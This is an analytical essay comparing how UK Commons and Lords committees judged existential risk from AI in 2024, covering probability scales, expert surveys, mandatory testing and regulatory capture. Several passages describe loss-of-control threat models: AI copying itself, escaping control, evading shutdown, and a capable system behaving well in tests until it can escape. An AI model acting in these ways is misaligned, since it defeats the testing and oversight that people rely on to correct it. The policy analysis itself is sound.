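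The committee left out the experts' caveats about those findings. The mathematics describes idealised agents, and nobody yet knew how well it would apply to real systems. Most of the research assumes that an agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers have considerable influence over the goals of the systems they train. Early experiments under more realistic conditions supported the idea only weakly. These caveats would have given the committee a reason for its conclusion that the risk was low, but it printed only the alarming findings.

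The seven paragraphs on the Existential challenge have seven footnotes. Three cite Government papers, two cite the scientific report, one cites *The Times* and one cites the committee's interim report. None cites a witness. The paragraphs don't mention Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, whose warning had brought extinction into the inquiry, or Jen Gennai of Google, who had come closest to rebutting it. Of the last seven challenges in the report, only two, on open-source models and copyright, cite evidence given to the inquiry. But in the Existential challenge the committee was endorsing a probability, and its members had heard some of the arguments about it in person.

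### What supports "low"

In paragraph 209 the committee wrote that the Government's "initial assessment" of existential risk "appears to be accurate". It gave no reason for this judgement, which directly follows the paragraph on the lack of consensus. It added that governments were right to keep talking to experts, given what might happen if the risks came about.

Seventy-five experts, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations, contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The British member of the panel was Dame Angela McLean, the Government's chief scientific adviser. The report recorded that some experts found loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some considered it a low-likelihood risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe.

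The White Paper's phrase closely matches the third opinion. The committee therefore adopted one of the three positions in its main source without explaining what was wrong with the other two. The experts had warned that the disagreement was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. The full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), still found that opinion varied greatly, and changed "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood" in its description of the third view.

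The scientific report supports a narrower claim. The experts found broad agreement that the AI systems of May 2024 posed no significant risk of loss of control, because their capabilities were too limited. They also pointed out that permanently losing control of some AI systems would not necessarily be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread beyond anyone's control without bringing down the internet.

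The words "not an immediate concern" suggest the committee meant, at least in part, that AI was unlikely to kill everyone in the next year or two. It had good grounds for that view. But the White Paper's phrase was about artificial general intelligence, which did not exist, and the weakness of existing systems cannot confirm a risk rating for a much stronger one.

The experts themselves drew a more active conclusion from their uncertainty, which was that the precautionary principle implied an "urgent need" to seek consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. One panel member, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, put on record that he found the report's tone excessively negative. He worried that policymakers might think the outlook was bleak whatever they did.

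### The Government's own scale

The Government had a scale that could have made the vague word "low" more exact. In the *National Risk Register* (2023), officials estimated the chance that a reasonable worst case of each risk would happen at least once in the next five years, or the next two for deliberate attacks. They sorted the risks into five bands of likelihood and scored the impact of each from 1 to 5. The top score, "catastrophic", covers events that kill more than 1,000 people.

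The table below shows the bands and the catastrophic risks in each. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, picked out several of these risks when the register appeared. As an example, the last column multiplies the 67 million deaths from an event that would kill everyone in the UK by the highest probability in each band.

| Chance in the period | Catastrophic risks in this band, 2023 | Expected deaths from extinction at the top of the band |
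|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Civil nuclear accident; radiation from a nuclear site abroad | 134,000 |
| 0.2% to 1% | None | 670,000 |
| 1% to 5% | Large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack; national power failure | 3.35 million |
| 5% to 25% | Pandemic | 16.75 million |
| Above 25% | None | No upper limit given |

Expected deaths are an average that allows comparison with smaller disasters, although in reality either nobody or everybody would die. An accident that would kill 1,000 people, with a 5% chance of happening, has an expected toll of 50. Extinction would have the same expected toll at a probability of less than one in a million. The impact scale does not show how many more people extinction would kill, because an event that kills 1,001 people and one that kills the whole population both get the top score for deaths.

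Officials did not score AI. They discussed it alongside climate change and other chronic risks that build up over time, and gave misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples of the harm it might do. The scored risks also had confidence ratings, which reflect the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind each estimate, but the White Paper gave none for its "low probability".

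The word alone does not identify a band. Officials described every risk in the register as a relatively low-likelihood event, including those above 25%. In the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), they wrote that a national power failure "remains" a low-likelihood risk, and in 2023 they had put its chance at 1% to 5%. The bottom band has no lower limit, so it would include a chance of one in a million, which gives 67 expected deaths. A reader of paragraph 209 cannot tell whether the committee meant 67 expected deaths or 3.35 million.

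According to an earlier description of their method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials could also leave a risk out of the national assessment if its chance was below one in 100,000 over the next one to two years, or if there was "not enough evidence to be able to assess it". After reading the scientific report, the committee might more naturally have put existential risk from AI in the second category.

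### The objection to the sums

The probabilities in such sums are guesses. In a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. A millionfold reduction would turn 670,000 expected deaths into fewer than one. If governments used such sums to decide spending, anyone who could imagine a terrible enough disaster would have a claim on the budget.

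Huw Price's rule for engineers is one reply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies similar reasoning to loss of control, arguing that an improbable event can be just as worrying as a probable one if it is severe enough. In the debate on the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, Lord Strasburger quoted Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had likened precautions against potentially devastating events to "fire insurance on our house". Homeowners don't work out the exact chance of a fire before buying insurance; they need only know that the chance is not negligible and that they can afford the premium.

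The comparison is imperfect because a homeowner knows what the insurer will pay, whereas nobody knows how far a given amount of spending on AI safety would reduce the chance of extinction. The sums therefore cannot be used to set a budget. They are more useful for testing whether a "low" risk can be set aside. Anyone who wants to do so has to believe that the chance is thousands of times smaller than 1%, and the committee cited nothing that would justify such confidence.

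### A survey of AI researchers

Better evidence about expert opinion was available by January 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each of three randomly chosen groups answered a different question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", a phrase close to the standard definition of existential risk.

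| What the researchers estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that people's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are well above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, 41% to 51% of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more. Still, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

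The figures have serious weaknesses, and the table shows one. Extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route, yet the group asked only about loss of control gave the higher median. Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the survey. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of beating people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation until 2116, although the two ideas are nearly the same.

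Grace and colleagues also warned that AI researchers are not known to be good at forecasting. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitation vague and offering $50, and they found no sign of a large bias. Participants who had thought more about the risks tended to give higher estimates. This might be because the arguments are persuasive, or because worried people spend more time on them.

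Expertise in AI is also different from expertise in its dangers. A 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Well-known researchers' estimates of P(doom) ranged from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy).

The larger survey can be made to support the committee if its estimates are spread evenly over a century. A 5% chance would then come to about 0.26% in any five years, and the mean of 14.4% to about 0.77%. Both fall in the register's second-lowest band, which most people would call low. But an even spread is unrealistic. The danger depends on machines that do not exist yet, so the chance would be smaller at first and larger later. A five-year register is badly suited to such a risk, because a rating of "low" that is right for one edition may be wrong two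 or three editions later.

The committee did not mention the survey, although the scientific report had cited it, in its section on loss of control, on how soon advanced AI might arrive. The survey could not have shown that "low" was wrong, but it showed that a large share of published AI researchers would have chosen a higher number than most people expect from that word.

### Who would watch the risk

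In paragraph 210 the committee told regulators to concentrate on "here-and-now impacts" when they applied the White Paper's principles. Assessing and responding to existential risk would be mainly a job for "the UK's national security apparatus", with support from the AI Safety Institute.

There was a practical case for this, since the committee had found that regulators were short of staff and money. It called the Government's extra £10 million for them "clearly insufficient". Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms, was already taking on many new online safety duties. Asking such bodies to guard against human extinction as well would have taken them away from work they understood.

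The committee did not say which part of the security apparatus it meant, or what that part could do if it found a dangerous system. The Institute was not a regulator, and had said it would not declare any system safe or take responsibility for decisions to release one. As in the interim report, treating the risk as a matter of national security also fits the threat from hostile states and terrorists better than the threat from a system that escapes the control of a well-meaning company.

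The arrangement depended heavily on testing. Elsewhere in the report, the committee accepted that some AI models would remain unexplainable and advised regulators to focus on checking their outputs. It also conceded that a person might not be able to supervise a very powerful and complex model adequately. People who cannot understand or reliably supervise a system have to test it, and they would want to test the most dangerous systems before release.

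In paragraphs 90 to 92, the committee said the Institute might not be able to do this. Nine companies had backed the testing plan at Bletchley Park. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI among them. In April 2024, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the Institute early access to a model, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet done so.

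The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did not know whether this was true, but wrote that, if so, it would undermine the Institute's mission. It asked the Government to publish a list of the models the Institute had tested before release, with a summary of the findings and any changes the developers had made or refused to make. It also wanted ministers to name any company that had refused access and give its reasons.

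The committee was unsure whether the Institute could see new models, but it did not connect this doubt to its verdict on existential risk, which the doubt directly affects. In May 2024 the Institute had published results for five models, all already available to the public. Such tests can support the view that released models are fairly safe, but the first system capable of escaping control would presumably be a new one. The committee therefore had less reason to be confident that it would notice the risk rising.

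Access later improved. In April 2026 the Institute was the only government body outside the United States to test Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

### If the risk increased

In the last paragraph, 211, the committee said that if people came to think existential risk was more acute, countries should discuss the implications and a possible response in international forums such as the AI safety summits. It did not say who would decide that the risk had increased, or what evidence would be enough. Without a starting figure, an increase would also be hard to show.

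The committee was more careful about ordinary legislation than about existential risk. In paragraph 34 it asked ministers to set out the criteria that would trigger a new AI law, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. In paragraph 35 it asked for a quarterly report to Parliament on whether AI had met them. A similar list for existential risk might have included the abilities that the Institute already planned to test for, such as a system's ability to copy itself.

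Paragraph 211 is also in some tension with paragraph 204, a page earlier. There the committee welcomed future summits as places to discuss safety risks, including longer-term ones, but did not want them to lead to a global regime for governing AI. It was "unconvinced that such a prospect is either realistic or desirable".

The two paragraphs do not contradict each other outright. Countries can talk without creating a regime, and they could sign a treaty on one danger, such as the off-switch treaty Russell wanted, while keeping their own laws on everything else. The committee's main complaint, in paragraph 203, was about making rules uniform for its own sake, and it expressly set the discussion of safety aside. At the Seoul summit that week, 27 countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks from AI.

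Cohen had argued that countries would hold back from a deadly technology only if their rivals did too, and Patrick Vallance had told the committee that no country could protect itself alone. If a summit concluded that the danger was real, an effective response would probably need common rules and a way to check that everyone kept them. Such a system would look much like the regime the committee doubted. The committee sent the problem to international forums without saying what it would want them to do in that case.

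### The meeting of 23 May

Rishi Sunak called the general election on 22 May 2024. The committee met the next day to agree its report, with Stephen Metcalfe in the chair. The other members present were Chris Clarkson, Tracey Crouch, James Davies and Katherine Fletcher. Three of the five had discussed extinction with witnesses the year before. Crouch had asked the question that led to Cohen's warning, Fletcher had asked Google and Microsoft a version of the same question, and Metcalfe had called one of Cohen's scenarios unrealistic.

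The text mentions an announcement made in Seoul on 22 May, and several footnotes cite web pages that the staff had looked at on the day of the meeting. The members therefore had less than a week to consider the scientific report, their main source for the conclusion on existential risk.

Greg Clark missed the meeting but later presented the report as "an agenda that the new Government should follow" in a press release from the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The minutes give no reason for his absence or any other member's, and the date is not evidence that anyone stayed away on purpose or that those present hurried. The minutes record no amendment and no vote against. Minutes of this kind omit discussion, so they do not show whether anyone questioned the word "low".

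## How the Lords committee's conclusions differed

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, nearly four months before the Commons committee published its verdict. The thirteen peers called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". Unlike the MPs, they specified the period their judgement covered. They also asked for safety tests that developers could not refuse.

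Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired the committee. Its inquiry opened on 7 July 2023, according to UK Parliament's *Large language models*, and examined how these models might develop over the next three years. Members heard 41 witnesses, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, advised them. In UK Parliament's transcript of the first hearing, the chair said the committee wanted to look at "the here and now", a phrase the MPs later used in their own verdict.

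### A threshold for catastrophe

The peers took their definition of a catastrophe from the National Risk Register, which gives its top score for harm to events that cause more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties, or losses of tens of billions of pounds. A "minor" event kills up to eight people, and a "moderate" one kills 41 to 200. The peers described existential risk separately from this scale, as "a global threat to human life".

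This distinction avoided the confusion of catastrophic and existential risk in the MPs' interim report, but it left a very large gap between the two. The peers compared existential risk to a nuclear war between superpowers, which they estimated would kill two to five billion people, and to a biological disaster that ended humanity, which would kill more than seven billion. They had no separate term for an event that killed ten million people, which would be far above the threshold for catastrophe but far below either estimate. Some people would survive the nuclear war, so "a global threat to human life" is a looser standard than extinction.

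The peers expected that over the next three years AI would mainly make existing crimes cheaper and easier. They named cyber-attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse images and disinformation, and rated the likely effects as minor to moderate. Terrorism had killed 93 people in England and Wales in the 18 years to March 2021, which gives some idea of the scale they had in mind.

They also described three ways a catastrophe might happen. First, a model might help someone make and release a biological or chemical weapon. There was evidence that models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, explain how to engineer them and suggest suppliers who were unlikely to raise the alarm. An attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably a sophisticated laboratory. Second, AI agents might carry out advanced cyber-attacks, improving and partly copying themselves as they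 went. Third, a model that ran part of the electricity grid or a military planning system might suddenly fail, and engineers might struggle to repair it because they could not understand how it worked.

The Lords committee concluded that catastrophes of this kind were "not likely within three years" but could not be ruled out. Members were more troubled by the lack of warning signs. Dame Angela McLean, the Government's chief scientific adviser, told them that scientists understood the signs of a pandemic but had not agreed on any for an AI catastrophe. The peers called this an "intelligence blind spot". It also weakens their forecast, because the absence of warning signs is little reassurance to people who do not know what to look for.

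The peers treated "uncontrollable proliferation" as a separate problem, meaning the loss of control over who has a model, which can happen even if the model does only what its users want. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Developers could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars. Closed models gave only partial protection, since hackers, spies or disgruntled employees might leak them. The peers thought a complete ban on powerful open models would be disproportionate and probably would not work. They asked the AI Safety Institute to find ways to track models after release and to review which kinds developers could safely publish.

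### Existential risk within three years and within ten

The peers cited the Government's discussion paper of October 2023 and followed its two routes by which people might lose control of AI. Their account began with governments or companies building extremely intelligent AI into important systems to gain an advantage. They wrote that no existing system could cause such a loss of control and that there was no consensus on how likely it was in the long term.

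The Lords committee concluded that there was a "non-zero likelihood (remote chance)" of existential risks materialising. It considered it "almost certain" that this would not happen within three years, a period that ends in February 2027. The committee wrote that it "seems highly likely" that this would not happen within ten years either, but dropped the word "seems" in its formal conclusion one paragraph later.

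The ten-year judgement is less reassuring than it sounds. British intelligence analysts use the same phrases on a fixed scale. A "remote chance" is at most 5%, "highly likely" means 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. On that scale, something highly likely not to happen still has a 10% to 20% chance of happening, which is too high to count as a remote chance. The peers probably had a much smaller chance in mind, but readers cannot tell how much smaller.

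The only percentage in the seven paragraphs on existential risk comes from surveys in which people in the industry gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Others thought such AI unlikely. If extinction requires AI at least as capable as people, the surveys' figure implies that the chance of extinction by 2035 is at most 10%, and perhaps far lower. This supports the ten-year judgement to the extent that the surveys are reliable, but the figure does not cover the years after 2035.

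The word "exaggerated" goes further than any of this. It appears in the executive summary but not in the seven paragraphs, where the peers wrote only that they hoped concerns would decline as people understood the technology better. *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024), UK Parliament's short guide to the report, says that a "robot apocalypse is not likely". A danger that is unlikely within the next ten years can still deserve more attention than it gets. To show that the fears were exaggerated, the peers needed an estimate of the risk to compare them with, and they had none.

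### What two professors told the peers

The computer scientists Phil Blunsom and Stuart Russell answered questions about extinction together on 19 September 2023. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), shows that they disagreed less than the chair invited them to.

Blunsom was a professor at Oxford and chief scientist of Cohere, which builds and sells language models. He said he did not see "a strong existential risk from large language models" that would need a national response like those to nuclear proliferation and climate change. In their report, the peers quoted the first part of this sentence but left out the comparison, which made an answer partly about priorities read as a flatter denial of the risk. Blunsom was also speaking only about language models, and had just mentioned superintelligence (intelligence beyond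 that of humans) as another possible source of danger.

Russell did not "completely disagree" with him about existing models. Russell thought they were "a piece of the puzzle", though not on the direct path to superintelligence. He thought the biggest missing piece was the ability to make long-term plans in the real world, the same ability Michael Cohen had told MPs to regulate.

Russell used AlphaGo, a program that beats people at the board game Go by planning 60 to 80 moves ahead, to explain the difficulty of planning far into the future. A robot might have to send its motors a command every thousandth of a second, so looking 70 steps ahead would cover less than a tenth of a second. People avoid this problem by planning in layers. For example, they decide to attend a committee at the House of Lords and work out later which foot to move first. Russell said an AI system that could do the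 same would be far more useful and far more dangerous.

The peers reported his main argument fairly, including his statement that he could not be certain researchers would need more than 20 years. They left out the sentence before it, in which he said some distinguished colleagues thought there might be "as little as five years" to work out what to do. That remark was relevant to a ten-year forecast, although it was about the time left to prepare rather than the time until extinction.

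They also left out his examples of how extinction might happen. An AI system pursuing a goal might use up the oxygen in the atmosphere. Or AI systems that talk to hundreds of millions of people might slowly make countries more hostile to each other, until they fought a nuclear war without knowing why. "It frightened the life out of me," said Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member of the committee.

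Russell was the only worried witness the peers named in those seven paragraphs. On the other side, besides Blunsom, they cited researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, who had written that the abilities of AI in 2023 were "meaningfully different" from those an existential threat would require. They also cited Owen Larter of Microsoft, who expected AI safety to mature in the coming years.

Several contributors, including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said concern about existential risk distracted from more limited and immediate dangers. The peers had warned at the start of the chapter that some organisations might have an interest in emphasising or downplaying risk, but they did not apply that warning to the companies they cited here.

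### Compulsory tests and a change of emphasis

The peers thought ministers were moving too far towards a "narrow view of high-stakes AI safety". During 2023 the Government had renamed its AI taskforce to stress risks at the frontier, and had disbanded two advisory boards whose work included spreading the benefits of AI. Dame Wendy Hall, who had also given evidence to the MPs, said the Government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks. McLean thought the Government's work was still balanced, although its public rhetoric had changed.

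The peers wanted more computing power, better training, and help for companies that grow out of university research. They argued that a stronger industry would make Britain better at safety. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told them that people who work on commercial models often gain the skills needed for safety research. The peers also wanted ethicists and social scientists among the AI Safety Institute's advisers.

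But the peers considered it "naïve" to think that companies' voluntary safety agreements would be enough in the long term. A recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown that the people who make such promises can suddenly lose their jobs. Britain had no testing agreements with Chinese companies, and it was unclear what ministers could do if any company released a very dangerous model.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended mandatory safety tests for "high-risk high-impact models". Developers would have to share the results with the Government, which could require safety changes, suspend a release, recall a model or order websites to remove it. The AI Safety Institute would develop the tests with industry, regulators and civil society, and would choose which models to test using a combination of measures, such as computing power and capability.

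The peers opposed a broad new law on language models because they thought the technology was too new. Compulsory tests would still need some legal basis, since a company can ignore a recall notice without legal force. The power to suspend a release would matter most for open models, because an order to remove one would not remove the copies people had already made.

Russell had asked for a stricter system. He said that a nuclear regulator does not let a company build a plant unless it shows that the design will fail no more than about once in 10 million years. He doubted that developers of language models could guarantee even that a system would not copy itself. He wanted red lines against self-copying, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. Systems that crossed a red line in testing would be disqualified, and those that crossed one after release would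 be recalled immediately.

The peers cited the nuclear comparison but did not put the same burden on developers. Under their plan, a company could release a model that had passed the tests, even if the company had not proved that the model was safe. Cohen had warned MPs that a capable system might behave well until it could escape control. Such a system might pass the tests. The peers did ask the Institute for ways to encourage developers to build systems that are safe by design.

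The peers also asked the Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, the technical steps that might lead to a catastrophe and the signs that one was approaching. The request did not mention extinction, but it would have helped with that risk too. GO-Science had written in October 2023 that an existential threat would require AI systems to outpace safeguards, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. The peers' catastrophic scenarios included AI that partly copies itself and AI that runs essential infrastructure, so the Institute would have been watching for some of the same abilities.

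### The two committees compared

| | Lords committee, February 2024 | Commons committee, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Large language models | The governance of AI in general |
| Time horizon | Three years, plus a ten-year judgement on existential risk | No fixed period |
| Probability of existential risk | "Remote chance"; "almost certain" not within three years, "highly likely" not within ten | "High impact but low probability", a phrase from the White Paper |
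| Catastrophe and extinction | Separate, with catastrophe starting above 1,000 deaths | No threshold; the interim report ran the two together |
| Who should act on existential risk | The Government, which must "monitor all eventualities" | National security bodies, with help from the AI Safety Institute |
| Compulsory tests | Yes, for high-risk, high-impact models | Not yet |
| What would reopen the question | Nothing specific for existential risk; warning signs requested for catastrophe | A view that the risk had become more acute |

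Both committees accepted that existential risk was possible, knew that experts disagreed about it and wanted ministers to focus mainly on more immediate harms. Both supported the White Paper's reliance on existing regulators but thought those regulators needed more resources. Neither put a percentage on existential risk or said how high the risk would have to be before governments should act differently.

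The Lords committee called concerns about existential risk exaggerated, but it recommended stricter rules on testing than the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee did. The peers wanted compulsory tests without waiting for voluntary ones to fail. The MPs wrote that existential risk "should not be ignored", but they were prepared to let voluntary testing continue for the time being. They wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if existing powers and voluntary commitments proved insufficient.

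### The debate of 21 November 2024

The House of Lords debated its committee's report nine months after publication. By then, Labour had won the general election. Stowell opened by saying that AI's ability to work autonomously was growing and that Britain needed better early warning of catastrophes. She thought the greatest danger was missing the technology's opportunities.

Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat who had not served on the committee, objected that it had devoted seven of its report's 259 paragraphs to existential risk. He took this as a sign that members "did not take that risk all that seriously". The count is weak evidence, because a short discussion can be careful and the MPs had also given the subject seven paragraphs, in a report of 211.

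He criticised the reasoning more strongly. The committee had written that it hoped concerns would decline, but he was "not happy to rely on hope" where humanity might get no second chance. He said an assurance covering three years was little comfort to anyone who expected to live longer, although he did not mention the committee's judgement about the next ten. He asked what the Government was doing about the risk, however small, that people would lose control of AI and it would wipe out humanity.

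Two other peers shared some of his concern. Lord Knight of Weymouth, who had joined the committee after it finished the report, agreed that an AI catastrophe was not imminent but thought the risk needed a regulatory response. Griffiths compared himself to Eeyore, the gloomy donkey in *Winnie-the-Pooh*, and recalled that he had dissented when Wooldridge urged members at the outset to keep a positive focus. He spoke of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the wartime atomic bomb project once he realised that Germany had stopped developing a bomb. Griffiths wanted similar warnings from scientists with inside knowledge of AI.

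Lord Vallance of Balham answered for the Government. In May 2023, as Sir Patrick Vallance, he had advised MPs to find out what assumptions lay behind the experts' disagreement, but as a minister he gave the House three experts' conclusions without explaining what they assumed. Yann LeCun of Meta had called the fears "preposterously ridiculous", Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted a middle way.

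Vallance said that a central team of officials and experts was monitoring the risks of AI, and that in the long term its work had to include assessing whether "autonomous harm" would emerge, when, and with what effect. He did not tell Strasburger what the team would do to reduce the risk. Vallance also promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models. But on mandatory safety testing, he said that the voluntary arrangement was "the correct one". He did not explain how the binding requirements would fit with voluntary testing.

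In her closing reply, Stowell denied that her committee had treated risk lightly. She said members had learned during the inquiry that the argument about existential threat was connected to "quite a significant power struggle" in the technology industry. She added that they had tried to notice where each message came from, so that fear of AI would not lead them to support rules that concentrated power.

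That was a good reason to ask who gained from a warning, but it could not show whether the warning was true, since a company can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. It also did not apply equally to everyone who gave warnings. Strasburger had told the House that Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely about the danger.

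## Why the two committees differed

Neither committee explained why its conclusions differed from the other's. The peers could not have, because they finished first. They mentioned the MPs' interim report in two footnotes, as background reading. The MPs cited the Lords report twice in their final report, but not on existential risk. Any explanation therefore has to come from comparing what the two committees asked, heard and wrote.

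Five explanations are plausible. They are listed here in order, starting with the one that has the strongest evidence:

1. Remit: the peers asked for forecasts covering three years, and the MPs did not.
2. Method: the peers rated dangers by size and date, while the MPs listed problems for policymakers to solve.
3. View of industry: the peers suspected that talk of extinction might help large companies shut out rivals.
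4. Timing: the peers reported soon after the Bletchley Park summit, and the MPs as an election began.
5. Witnesses: the peers heard from many more companies.

### Remit

In its call for evidence, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for a forecast of how language models would develop over the next three years, and what the greatest risks and opportunities would be in that time. It also asked, "How should we think about risk in this context?" The peers answered those questions directly when they concluded that a catastrophe was not likely within three years.

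The MPs asked about oversight and the law, and witnesses could answer without predicting anything. By the end of the inquiry, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also wanted its report to be "futureproof", so that whoever won the election could use it. That was a reason to avoid dates, because advice not to ignore a risk would stay useful for longer than a three-year forecast. The MPs never said this was why they left out a time limit, so the connection is an inference.

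The remit does not explain everything the peers wrote. They judged the next ten years, well beyond the period they had set themselves. They may have taken the decade from the surveys they had just cited about human-level AI by 2035, but they did not say so. They had also chosen language models as "a comparatively contained case study", yet their verdict on existential risk covered far more advanced AI. The three-year remit also gave them no reason to call anyone's fears exaggerated.

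### Method

The peers used the National Risk Register's scale of deaths and costs. They also followed the register in describing a "reasonable worst case" for each near-term danger. For disinformation, this was interference that damaged confidence in a national election and left people disputing the result long afterwards.

The MPs used the heading of each of their twelve challenges to tell policymakers what to do or think. Early in the final report they mentioned the Government's three categories of AI risk (harm to society, misuse, and AI that acts autonomously), but they did not use them to sort the challenges or compare their size. They adopted the White Paper's rating of existential risk.

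The committees differed in the same way on subjects unrelated to extinction. On jobs, the peers predicted that widespread unemployment was not imminent, while the MPs asked for a review of future skills and employment. The peers also predicted that open models were unlikely to overtake the best closed models within three years, while the MPs wrote that the real question was whether the market was diverse enough. This suggests that much of the contrast on existential risk came from how each committee worked rather than from a disagreement about extinction itself.

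Explaining the difference by method is partly circular, though, since it amounts to saying that one committee made a dated forecast because its report was full of dated forecasts. The peers' method also helped them least with existential risk, which they left out of their table, so they had to describe its likelihood in words alone.

The peers recognised part of this problem when they wrote that, without an agreed framework for assessing AI risks, it was "difficult to judge the magnitude of the issues". They asked the Government to publish a register of AI risks, preferably one that matched its assessment of other national dangers. Four months later, the MPs endorsed a probability without asking for anything similar.

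### Whether warnings of extinction serve large companies

Regulatory capture happens when rules meant to protect the public end up serving the companies they cover. The peers thought it could result from lobbying, or from officials knowing too little about a technology and relying on a few companies for advice.

The argument about AI starts from the cost of safety rules. A compulsory test costing £5 million would take less than 0.1% of Microsoft's annual UK revenue, which was about £8 billion in the year to June 2023, but half the revenue of a company with annual sales of £10 million. By the peers' figures, about 60% of Britain's 3,170 or so AI companies were micro-businesses, though few of them were likely to build language models. A large company might therefore welcome such a rule because it would hurt its rivals more, and warning that AI could kill everyone is one way to get it.

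The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told the peers that big AI businesses must not use "speculative claims of AI risk" to obtain a "government-protected cartel". Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, also saw "a very serious danger of regulatory capture". The peers agreed that the danger was real and growing. They wanted officials to measure how new policies affected competition and to invite outside criticism.

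The peers also looked into the financial interests of Ian Hogarth, the author of the "God-like AI" article, who had invested in AI businesses before the Government appointed him. Hogarth had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The peers wrote that there was no suggestion of a link between his investments, his appointment and later changes in policy, but they still wanted ministers to be more open about such arrangements.

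The best evidence that this suspicion affected the peers' conclusion comes from their chair, Baroness Stowell. Verdict's *Is the UK too focused on AI safety* reports her saying that some technology companies' "exaggerated predictions of an AI-driven apocalypse" must not lead to policies that exclude smaller competitors. The word "exaggerated" also appears in the committee's executive summary. In the House of Lords debate that November, another member, Lord Kamall, warned of "regulatory capture or rent seeking by the big players". These are the views of two of the thirteen members after the report was finished, and they do not prove that the whole committee chose "exaggerated" for that reason.

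The peers' own report contains a good reply to the argument. Google and Microsoft told the peers that powerful open models created security risks serious enough to require more safeguards. Both companies had an interest in closed models, so restrictions on open ones could have helped them. The peers still found the security risk credible, accepting that a warning could be right even if it suited the company that gave it.

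Critics of the warnings have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in technology companies, and Kamall had declared an unpaid place on the advisory board of the Startup Coalition. These interests do not make their argument wrong, just as a company's interest in frightening ministers does not make extinction less likely.

The argument is also a poor fit for some of the people who gave warnings. Michael Cohen wanted rules that would leave most AI products alone but restrict systems that plan far ahead, which large companies would have good commercial reasons to build. Michael Osborne had a business interest as a co-founder of Mind Foundry, but the company told the peers that "ill-conceived and strict regulation" would hamper opportunities, which it would be unlikely to say if it hoped to profit from strict rules.

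The MPs worried about the power of large developers, but their final report treated it as a matter for competition law and did not discuss regulatory capture. The Competition and Markets Authority was already looking into Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, and the MPs wanted it to impose fines or require changes to proposed mergers where it found abuses. The MPs praised the AI Safety Institute for recruiting experts from leading developers. The peers also supported bringing in people from industry, but wanted safeguards against conflicts of interest.

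If the peers distrusted companies, that could explain why they called fears of extinction exaggerated but still wanted compulsory tests, since they would have doubted both the companies' warnings and their promises. This is an inference. The peers gave another reason for the tests, that powerful models would spread to hostile states.

### Timing

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held its last hearings on 28 November 2023, less than four weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers had spent months talking about extreme risks. Hogarth had told the peers that the Government should deal with national security before "you can really start to think about the opportunities". Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, admitted that the tone of the Government's work had veered between innovation and risk, and said he hoped to talk about safety and innovation equally in future.

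The peers asked for a "rebalance", and one sentence of their summary both used the word "exaggerated" and warned against distracting policymakers. They may have been trying to correct ministers' priorities as much as estimate the danger. The MPs, who reported almost four months later, did not complain that ministers were paying too much attention to safety.

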